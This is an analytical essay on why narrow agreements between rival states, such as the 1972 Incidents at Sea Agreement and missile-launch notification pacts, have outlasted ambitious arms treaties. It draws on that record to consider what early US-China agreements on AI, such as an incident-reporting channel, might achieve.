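# Why narrow international agreements outlast ambitious ones, and what that means for the first agreements on AI

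## What makes an agreement narrow or ambitious, and what counts as lasting?

Some international agreements cover a single small matter, such as the warning one state gives another before it tests a missile. Others set out to cut whole arsenals. Several small agreements between rival powers have continued through wars and broken relations, but larger treaties between the same rivals have ended. If the small ones lasted because they were small, their history matters for the first agreements on AI between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Two months later President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while President Xi Jinping called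 for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). With Washington opposed to global rules, small bilateral steps are the most likely, and the record of earlier agreements is the best available guide to which of them might last.

### The legal forms

In international law, a treaty is any agreement that binds the states that join it, whatever its title. American law uses the word more sparingly, and the difference matters because the United States is a party to so many of the relevant agreements. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for the US Congress, separates three forms:

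- A **treaty** in the American sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it, that is, formally confirm that the country accepts it.
- An **executive agreement** binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but the president concludes it without sending it to the Senate for approval.
- A **non-binding instrument**, often a political statement or "political commitment", creates no legal duty. Governments that break one pay a political price at most.

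Executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the international agreements of the United States, according to estimates that Mulligan cites. Some rest on an act of Congress or an earlier treaty, and others on the president's constitutional powers alone. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War rested on those powers alone, so the form of an agreement is a poor guide to its importance.

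The form of an agreement affects how hard it is to bring into force. By custom, presidents submit arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties, and the Senate has declared that it will consider militarily significant limits on American forces only as treaties. An agreement to cut missiles therefore needs a two-thirds vote, or 67 votes if every senator is present, while an agreement to give notice of missile tests usually does not.

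Political statements can be ambitious or modest. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, 35 states made non-binding commitments on borders, human rights, economic cooperation and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The AI understandings of September 2026 were modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

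An expiry date ends an agreement automatically unless the parties renew it. The American-Soviet Interim Agreement of 1972 on strategic weapons, for example, had a term of five years because both sides meant it as a stopgap while they negotiated a permanent agreement. An agreement with a short term can still last if the parties keep renewing it. A treaty on the maritime boundary between the United States and Cuba went to the Senate in 1978 and was never ratified, but American administrations have continued to apply the boundary through a series of two-year executive agreements.

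A withdrawal clause lets one party leave early on stated terms. The one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons, is typical of arms control. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Each state judges this for itself, so the clause slows an exit but rarely prevents it. A political commitment may not require even that delay. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States treated the deal as non-binding and left in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform agreements on AI, recounts that Iran at first kept to its side, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

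### Breadth and depth

Suppose two states share a fishery. Under Agreement A, which is narrow, they exchange catch figures once a year. Under Agreement B, which is ambitious, they halve their fishing fleets and let each other's inspectors check.

*Breadth* is the number of activities and parties that an agreement covers. Agreements A and B have the same breadth, since each covers two states and one fishery. They differ in *depth*, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. This definition comes, nearly word for word, from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). They measure depth by what a treaty requires, because that is the standard for judging compliance, and they note that the change a treaty actually achieves may be quite different.

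An agreement's depth can't be determined from its text alone, because depth is measured against what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose each state has 100 boats and would otherwise have kept them all. Agreement B then makes each state give up 50 boats. But if the fish were already disappearing and owners would have scrapped 40 boats anyway, the same agreement removes only 10 more. Downs and colleagues admit that any such estimate is crude. They suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it as the baseline. In the fishery, those two baselines could give depths of 50 boats and 10 boats.

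An agreement's depth can also differ between its parties. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states to keep doing what they already do, which is not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty is shallow for those states but very deep for a government that wants a bomb. Agreement A might work the same way, requiring almost nothing of a state that already publishes its catch and rather more of one that keeps its figures secret.

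A *narrow* agreement covers one closely defined activity and requires little change, as Agreement A does. An *ambitious* agreement covers many activities, requires large changes, or both. People tend to call any agreement on one subject narrow, but Agreement B is ambitious even though it concerns a single fishery. Conversely, an agreement among forty states to exchange catch figures for every sea on earth would be very broad but would hardly change what any fishing boat did.

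An agreement's legal form also doesn't show how deep it is. The United States considered the Iran deal non-binding, yet the deal required Iran to restrict a major national programme and open it to inspectors.

### Four senses of success

When people say that a treaty has held, they may mean that it is still in force, that the parties still carry it out, that they obey it fully, or that it has done some good. A treaty can meet some of these standards without meeting the others.

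An agreement is *in force* when it is legally valid, whether or not anyone acts on it. It is *working* when the parties still carry it out, with officials routinely sending the notices, holding the meetings and following the rules. An agreement that is in force but no longer working is a *dead letter*. *Compliance* is stricter than working, and means that each party honestly does everything the text requires. Finally, an agreement may make the world better, which in the fishery means more fish in the sea than there would have been without it.

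Here are five possible histories of the fishery.

| What happens | In force? | Working? | Full compliance? | More fish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement A: after three years both ministries stop sending figures, and neither state withdraws | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement A: the figures arrive every year, but one state invents its own | Yes | Outwardly | No | No |
| Agreement A: the figures are accurate, and both fleets fish as before | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
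| Agreement B: inspectors visit, but each state scraps only a third of its boats | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Agreement B: the text expires, and both states keep their fleets small | No | Yes | No duty remains | Yes |

The first row is the dead letter, an agreement that is still legally valid but has no other effect. Governments have little reason to withdraw formally from such agreements, because withdrawal attracts attention and neglect does not. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came close to this condition. According to Wasil and colleagues, the commission that oversaw it did not meet after October 2021, Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty remained in force until it expired in February 2026. It was not quite a dead letter,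 because both governments said they would keep to its limits on warheads and launchers, but without inspections neither could fully check that the other was doing so.

False reporting, as in the second row, is hard to see from outside because the routine appears to be working. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, hold regular review conferences. While these continued, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that only defectors revealed. The convention had no inspections that could have found it. Whaling is a closer parallel to the fishery, and Raustiala reports evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear to be within its quota.

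The whaling treaties also illustrate the third row, perfect compliance with no effect. Raustiala writes that for most of their history they set total quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance on paper was nearly perfect, and the rules changed almost nothing. States may even comply by accident. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states met many of their environmental commitments in full because their factories had closed. Similarly, a jump in fuel prices could keep boats off the fishing grounds and leave both states in compliance with Agreement B without either government doing anything. If states mostly sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway, high compliance shows little about the power of agreements, which is a serious challenge to the whole pattern.

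A rule that people widely break can still do good, as in the fourth row. Raustiala's example is the speed limit, which most drivers exceed but which still seems to slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before, but in the first few months the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Most of these faster drivers were from out of state, perhaps attracted by the absence of a limit, so even this unusually clean test leaves some doubt about how much the old limit had restrained residents.

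Treaties seldom offer a test as good as Montana's. An analyst usually has to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, and it is very uncertain what state the world would have been in. Fish may recover because the fleets shrank, or because the water cooled. Raustiala therefore uses a more modest standard and counts a rule as effective if it brings about a desired change in behaviour, whether or not it solves the underlying problem. That is sensible, but an agreement could meet this standard and do no good, for example if two states halved their fleets and a third took the fish.

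Of the four, working is the best measure of whether an agreement has *lasted*. Being in force is too easy a test, because an agreement can stay in force after governments stop using it, and compliance often depends on facts that governments hide. Outsiders can often find out whether officials still send notices and attend meetings. In May 2026, for example, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026), the American military command for the region, hosted Chinese naval officers in Honolulu for a twice-yearly working group on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. The meeting shows that the agreement behind it was working. Judging whether the agreement has made encounters safer would require records of the encounters themselves.

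The same distinction applies to promises governments have only just made. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agencies are ready to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, leaders' backing on AI "produces a channel rather than a process". Governments could keep such a channel open for years without using it.

### Four possible causes of survival

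Four hypotheses might explain why some agreements keep working for decades, but the cases may not support them.

- **Low cost:** an agreement survives because carrying it out costs so little that no government gains much by stopping.
- **Self-interest:** an agreement survives because each party benefits from carrying it out, even while it distrusts or opposes the other.
- **Ritual:** an agreement survives because a scheduled exchange or meeting, repeated whether or not there is business to settle, becomes a habit that officials continue unless someone decides to end it.
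- **Absence of verification:** an agreement survives because, without inspections, the parties have no intrusion to resent and less evidence of cheating to quarrel over.

Low cost and self-interest don't always go together. Agreement A would cost little even if neither state ever looked at the other's figures, while Agreement B could cost a lot and still be well worth having for two states that depend on the same fish. Ritual has supporters in the AI debate. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to acquire a "habit of talking" before a crisis.

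The hypothesis about verification is the most contentious. Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their cases. They call verification essential and say that its absence undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. But the two positions are compatible if one is about whether an agreement achieves its aim and the other is about whether it lasts. The convention failed to stop a Soviet weapons programme, but it is still in force and its parties still meet.

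Small agreements also tend to have several of these features together. Agreement A is cheap, runs on a yearly schedule and has no inspectors, so if it lasted fifty years, its survival alone would not show which feature was responsible. Separating the features' effects requires agreements that have some of them but not others, such as a cheap one with no regular schedule, or a costly one with inspectors that lasted anyway.

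## What became of the agreements signed in Moscow in May 1972?

Between 22 and 30 May 1972, President Richard Nixon met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow, and their governments signed eight agreements. Some covered a single activity, while others covered whole classes of nuclear weapons or the entire relationship between the two countries. The same two governments signed all eight in the same political mood, so differences in how long the agreements lasted are probably due in part to the agreements themselves.

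| Agreement | Signed | Main content | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 23 May | Joint research under a joint committee | In force until a new agreement replaced it in 1994 |
| Medical science and public health | 23 May | Joint research under a joint committee | In force until a new agreement replaced it in 1994 |
| Space | 24 May | A joint docking in orbit, shared data | Lapsed in 1982; successors in 1987 and 1992 |
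| Science and technology | 24 May | Exchanges of scientists, joint projects | Lapsed in 1982; successors from 1989 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May | Rules for warships and military aircraft that meet | Still in force; no known yearly review since 2021 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 26 May | Strict limits on missile defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 26 May | Five-year freeze on missile launchers | Expired in 1977; both sides broadly kept to it until 1986 |
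| Basic Principles of Relations | 29 May | Twelve general principles of conduct | Never renounced, but of little influence after 1973 |

### The arms agreements and the Basic Principles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty constrained the two countries' militaries more than anything else the countries signed that week. If either country built a national shield of interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads, the other would probably build more missiles to get through it, so both agreed to do without one. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty had no expiry date. Each side monitored the other with satellites rather than inspectors, and a commission of officials met at least twice a year to deal with complaints.

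The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived serious disputes. In 1983 President Reagan began a research programme on missile defence in space, and two years later his administration reinterpreted the treaty to permit more testing. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and admitted the breach in 1989. The treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted its limits. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the country had to defend itself against missiles from smaller hostile states. By then the treaty had lasted almost thirty years and outlived the Soviet Union, which is a good record for an ambitious agreement.

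The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. It expired in October 1977, before a replacement was ready. Both governments said they would keep to its limits anyway, and they broadly did so until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The freeze was less ambitious than it looks, at least for the United States, which had stopped adding launchers in 1967. The United States was instead fitting several warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed.

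The Basic Principles were the broadest of the eight. Nixon and Brezhnev promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. The document contained no limits, inspections or schedule of meetings. In October 1973, seventeen months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the superpowers supplied opposite sides, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world to deter a Soviet intervention. The principles were easy to sign, but obeying them would have meant giving up much of the rivalry. Neither government ever renounced them, though it is hard to find a decision that they changed.

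### The cooperation accords

The four accords on the environment, health, space and science were far more modest. They set up joint committees and projects, and each government could do as much or as little under them as it liked. Their best-known result was the docking of an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft in July 1975.

Even so, only two of the four survived the next crisis. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, and in 1982 he let the space and science accords lapse. The environment and health accords stayed in force. One reason may be the renewal clauses. The space and science accords ran for five years and continued only if both sides agreed to extend them, while the environment and health accords renewed themselves every five years unless one side gave notice. Reagan could therefore end cooperation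 on space by doing nothing, but would have had to give notice to end cooperation on cancer research. Another reason may be that Washington worried more about losing valuable technology through space and science exchanges than through medical ones.

New agreements eventually replaced all four. The United States and Russia are still partners in the International Space Station, but much of the other scientific work ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with Russian state institutions.

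### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The agreement that naval officers call INCSEA came out of two decades of dangerous encounters. In the 1950s American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died in the resulting confrontations, according to McKinney's (2019) review of the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*. In the 1960s the confrontations moved to the sea, where Soviet spy ships disguised as trawlers followed American aircraft carriers and the two sides' ships sometimes collided. The trawlers were unarmed, which limited the danger, but later in the decade Soviet warships began to behave the same way.

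In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from the carrier USS Hornet. A year later, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after passing close to the carrier USS Essex several times, killing all aboard the bomber. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes these incidents as the culmination of nearly a decade of low passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks.

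The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the talks' practical nature and the lack of political attention. The Soviets seem to have wanted an agreement because they feared that their own young, inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation.

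The hardest question was how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet negotiators wanted to set limits in metres, while the U.S. Navy wanted only general rules of conduct. The historian Richard Moss writes in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that both sides could return to the issue. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the text on 25 May 1972.

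It turned good seamanship into a mutual obligation:

- **Keeping clear.** Ships must follow the international "rules of the road", stay well clear of one another and avoid hindering the other side's formations, especially when ships are launching or recovering aircraft.
- **Surveillance.** A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it, for example by forcing it into awkward manoeuvres.
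- **Harassment.** Commanders may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- **Signals.** Ships use recognised signals to tell each other what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft or exercising with a submerged submarine.
- **Warnings.** Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

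The agreement also set up a way to handle complaints. Each navy reports incidents through the naval attachés, who represent the two navies in Washington and Moscow, rather than through the foreign ministries. Naval delegations meet once a year to review the incidents. Their first meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

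As the Federation of American Scientists notes in its summary, the agreement doesn't affect the size, weapons or structure of either side's forces. It also leaves both navies free to sail where they please. It applies on and over the high seas, but not in territorial waters. Its restrictions do little about submarines that stay submerged. Its definition of aircraft covers only those with a crew, which matters for later proposals to copy the agreement for autonomous weapons. Like the health accord, the agreement renews automatically, in its case every three years, unless one side gives notice.

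### How it fared in crises

The October 1973 war exposed the weakness of the Basic Principles and was also the naval agreement's first serious test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The agreement made the standoff safer, but Soviet missile ships still trailed the American carriers closely enough to strike them if the two countries went to war.

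A harder test came in the spring of 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The U.S. Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and complained of six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents later that month. The yearly review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May, and Washington came close to putting it off, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, considered a postponement. Pentagon officials had already thought about delaying the meeting or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna, and on 29 April a vice admiral asked them to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

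M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. He warned that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so a run of violations was a reason to hold it. The Pentagon took his advice, and the delegation went to Moscow on schedule.

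The Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion of Afghanistan by declining the lavish social events outside the capital. Their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The hospitality stayed plain for several years. In 1979 the Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks remained cordial, however. After the 1983 meeting, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Soviets adopted a new kind of harassment, the Americans raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the U.S. Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

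The agreement did not apply close to shore, and this gap led to trouble in February 1988. Two American warships, USS Yorktown and USS Caron, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of "innocent passage", under which foreign ships may cross a country's coastal waters if they do no harm. Soviet ships rammed both. The two navies could still discuss the incident at the review that summer, where a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that his own government back off.

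The governments settled the legal dispute outside the agreement, in talks on the law of the sea that began in 1986. At Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, they issued a *Joint Statement* accepting a common interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. According to McKinney, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States tacitly accepted that it no longer had to demonstrate that right provocatively.

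Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought back low passes. That April, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) quotes the commander of the Black Sea Fleet explaining that the aim was to show a readiness to use force. President Putin said the decision had not been his and called it "hooliganism" by the commanders. If he was telling the truth, this was the danger the Soviet negotiators had feared in 1971. The passes continued in 2016, when two Su-24s repeatedly flew low over the same ship in the Baltic, and in February 2017, when another Su-24 passed within 200 yards of USS Porter at more than 500 knots.

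These encounters revived the old argument about fixed distances. In 2016 a retired admiral who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee complained that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come. In 2017 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, listed it among the agreements the two countries could update. Moss sees merit in fixed distances for aircraft, because radar and satellite positioning now make them easy to measure, but the U.S. Navy still opposed them when he wrote.

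Neither the United States nor Russia withdrew from the Incidents at Sea Agreement after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Winkler argued that it was meant for just such times. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in the water. The 1972 agreement did not cover the drone because it had no crew.

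### Do the yearly reviews still take place?

There is no public sign of an INCSEA review since May 2021, though the public record of earlier reviews is fairly full. The meetings continued after Russia seized Crimea, even though American law then restricted military cooperation with Russia. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records a review in Moscow on 8 June 2016, and another followed in the United States in July 2017. The U.S. Navy announced another in Moscow in July 2018, and its *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reported one in Washington. The navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. They met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

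The interruption may have begun before the invasion. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) dates the suspension of high-level military contacts between the two countries to autumn 2021. They agreed in February 2026 to restore those contacts, but the contacts are separate from the naval reviews, and it is unclear whether the reviews will also resume. In October 2026 Ryabkov said the two countries had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the margins of other events (RIA Novosti, *Russia and the US Have No Dialogue on Arms Control, Ryabkov Says*, 2026). The reviews have stopped for several years before and then resumed, so the present gap does not prove that they are over.

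Russia's similar agreements with American allies are in mixed condition. Twelve members of NATO, including the United States, signed one with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Norway still uses its own, and its armed forces planned consultations with Russia for November or December 2026, according to Life.ru's *Norway Plans Consultations with Russia on Preventing Incidents at Sea* (2026). Denmark never signed one, and in October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that the Danish government had refused to discuss the idea. The embassy had renewed its appeal after a Russian corvette fired flares towards a Danish military helicopter (Kartashov, *Denmark Rejects Russian Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea*, 2026). Russia blamed the Danes for the encounter, so the offer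 was partly a way to criticise them, but Russia was still proposing this kind of agreement in the fifth year of the war.

The American agreement is only partly working. Its rules still bind both navies, but the meeting at which their officers compared notes appears to have stopped.

### Why it worked, and whether it did

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the best-known early explanation in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). He stressed that both navies had a strong interest in avoiding incidents, which could cost them ships and men and might start a war that neither government wanted. The agreement served this interest without reducing either fleet. Naval officers also dealt with the complaints themselves, and because the public paid little attention, politicians had little to gain by attacking the agreement or using it for publicity.

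Winkler, who wrote the standard history, places more weight on procedure. According to McKinney, Winkler thinks the agreement would not have lasted without the attaché channel and the yearly reviews. The events of 1980 support him, since Cifrino won the argument partly because a regular meeting already existed and cancelling it carried a legal risk. But Winkler's history uses almost no Russian sources, as McKinney points out, so it can't show whether Soviet officers valued the meetings for the same reasons.

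Pedrozo suggests that one Soviet motive, which had little to do with safety, was to raise the navy's standing at home. The agreement gave the Soviet Navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Soviet army did not have. He also argues that the agreement depended on a shared interest in open seas, and for this reason, among others, he opposed a similar one with China.

Some of the evidence fits a less favorable view, that the agreement changed the form of naval confrontation without easing it. On this view, the two navies kept competing wherever the agreement did not restrict them. McKinney himself writes that it "essentially regulated the game of naval chicken". Warships went on trailing each other after 1972, and Lehman's praise of the reviews implies that the Soviets kept trying new kinds of harassment. The ramming of 1988 took place in territorial waters, where the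 rules did not apply, and American and Russian submarines collided underwater in 1992 and 1993.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, a large drop but not the near-elimination of unsafe behaviour that he also claims. Relations were also better generally in those years, which might have calmed the navies anyway. But Lehman said in 1985, after several of the worst years of the late Cold War, that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations can't explain that, and Lehman, who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an agreement with Moscow. The agreement probably made encounters on the high seas safer. It did not make the navies less hostile, but the negotiators had not tried to do that.

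### What eight agreements can and cannot show

The summit is more useful for ruling out simple explanations of why agreements last than for proving one. The space and science accords required little of either side but still lapsed within ten years. Avoiding verification was not enough either, since the Basic Principles had no inspectors and soon had little effect. Regular meetings did not save the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once an American president wanted missile defences more than the treaty's limits.

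Self-interest fits all eight cases, partly because one can always say, after an agreement has survived, that it must have served both sides. The explanation is more convincing where there is independent evidence of the interest, as there is for the navies. Both had lost people or damaged ships before they signed, and both could expect to keep meeting at sea as long as they had fleets.

Beyond that, these cases are not enough to separate the causes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had all four proposed causes of survival, and it also renewed automatically, attracted little publicity and was run by the two navies rather than the foreign ministries. Even its lack of verification is debatable, because the other side witnesses every close pass.

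The eight outcomes also amount to fewer than eight pieces of evidence. Reagan ended both the space and science accords in a single decision over Poland, so those two count as little more than one. How long the agreements lasted is not comparable either, because the missile treaty regulated a technology that changed a great deal in thirty years, whereas the problem of large ships passing too close to each other is much the same as it was in 1972.

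## Which agreements kept working through wars and broken relations?

The Moscow agreements all involved the same two governments, which have signed and abandoned many others since 1972. Rivals elsewhere have kept agreements going through wars of their own. By February 2026, almost every agreement that limited nuclear or conventional arms had expired or collapsed. Only a "few limited confidence building measures" remained, according to *End of New START*, an analysis by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Such measures, which include notices and hotlines, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. This fits the idea that agreements last because they are small, but some much larger agreements between rivals have also lasted for decades.

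### Notices of missile launches

In the first minutes of flight, a test missile looks much like an attacking one on radar, and the officers watching have little time to decide which it is. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

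In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union first promised to give each other notice of missile launches, but only for missiles that would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, describes what happened next. In 1982 Reagan proposed notice of every long-range launch, but the Soviet side refused to consider such measures separately from a treaty on weapons. The two sides later discussed notices as part of START, the treaty that would cut long-range nuclear weapons. In May 1988, three years before START was completed, they moved the notices into a separate agreement, which they signed by the end of the month.

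The 1988 agreement has six short articles. Each side must tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area of any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours before launch. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no second message. The two sides send notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that are staffed around the clock. The agreement has no expiry date, and either side may end it on a year's notice.

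The agreement only requires each side to send a few messages, which tell the other side when to have its ships and aircraft in place to watch. This military disadvantage is small because both countries already publish warnings to pilots and sailors before a missile comes down at sea.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. A month later Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, appeared to say that Russia would also stop notifying the United States of missile launches. The next day he explained that Russia would keep sending the notices under the 1988 agreement, as the Westmeath Examiner reported in *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. That October a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that Russia was still sending them, according to TASS's *Russia continues to notify US of ballistic missile launches*.

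In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ryabkov said in an interview covered by TASS (*Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well*) that Russia had notified the United States "shortly before" the launch. The agreement requires 24 hours' notice and covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, so Russia had either given late notice under the agreement or given notice voluntarily outside it. Either way, the United States knew to expect the launch, even though it was arming the country under attack.

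The notices also outlasted New START. In March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, the United States tested a Minuteman III missile. Asked whether Washington had given notice, Ryabkov replied that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). When Russia tested its heavy Sarmat missile in May, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, SpaceWar reported. In August the Russian foreign ministry said the two countries were still exchanging notices, according to the state broadcaster RT (2026).

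Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials, and Alberque and colleagues acknowledge that information on compliance is largely confidential. Neither side has accused the other of failing to comply, so they infer that both do. The inference is reasonable, since each side's satellites can detect the other's launches and each has been quick to publicise breaches of other agreements. The notices are not guaranteed to continue, however. Before New START expired, Ryabkov said their future would depend on American conduct, according to Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*.

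### Notices between other rivals

India and Pakistan signed their own agreement in October 2005, seven years after both had tested nuclear weapons. It requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day period in which either side plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Because the two countries share a border, launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from it and from the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. Missiles may not fly within 40 kilometres of either line or land within 75 kilometres of it. The agreement renews automatically unless one side gives notice to end it.

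The agreement has survived, but its record is patchy. Alberque and colleagues interviewed Indian and Pakistani officials between 2022 and 2025, and officials from each country complained that the other had failed to announce some launches. The agreement also doesn't cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch only two days later. Neither country withdrew after the fighting of May 2025, but outsiders have little way of telling how many of the notices arrive.

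Russia sought an agreement with China because most Chinese tests of long-range missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The two countries signed one in October 2009. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that fly in specified directions, broadly towards the other country, as well as space rockets. Each side sends a notice at least a day before a launch and a report within two days after it, but may leave two launches a year unannounced. This exemption makes the agreement easier for a secretive state to accept, but it also means that a missing notice does not prove a violation. In December 2020 the parties extended the agreement for ten years, which the Russian foreign ministry took as a sign of trust, according to TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says*. The two countries have only grown closer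 since 2009, so the agreement has not yet been tested by a crisis.

China has refused to make a similar agreement with the United States, possibly because it fears that notices would help American intelligence, but it sometimes sends them voluntarily. In September 2024, before its first long-range missile test over the Pacific since 1980, it notified several countries, reportedly including the United States. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reports that on 6 July 2026 China launched what appeared to be a submarine missile towards the Pacific. In August, 41 states responded to recent tests in the region with the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, which asks all relevant countries for at least a day's notice. China's ambassador rejected the request as "political" and pointed to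 the voluntary notices, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*.

### Why the Pacific Forum study favours modest notices

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, narrow and clearly defined notice agreements last when they address a real security concern. They argue that broader and more intrusive systems often fail because the parties lack a shared interest in them, and that agreements between two countries last better than those among many.

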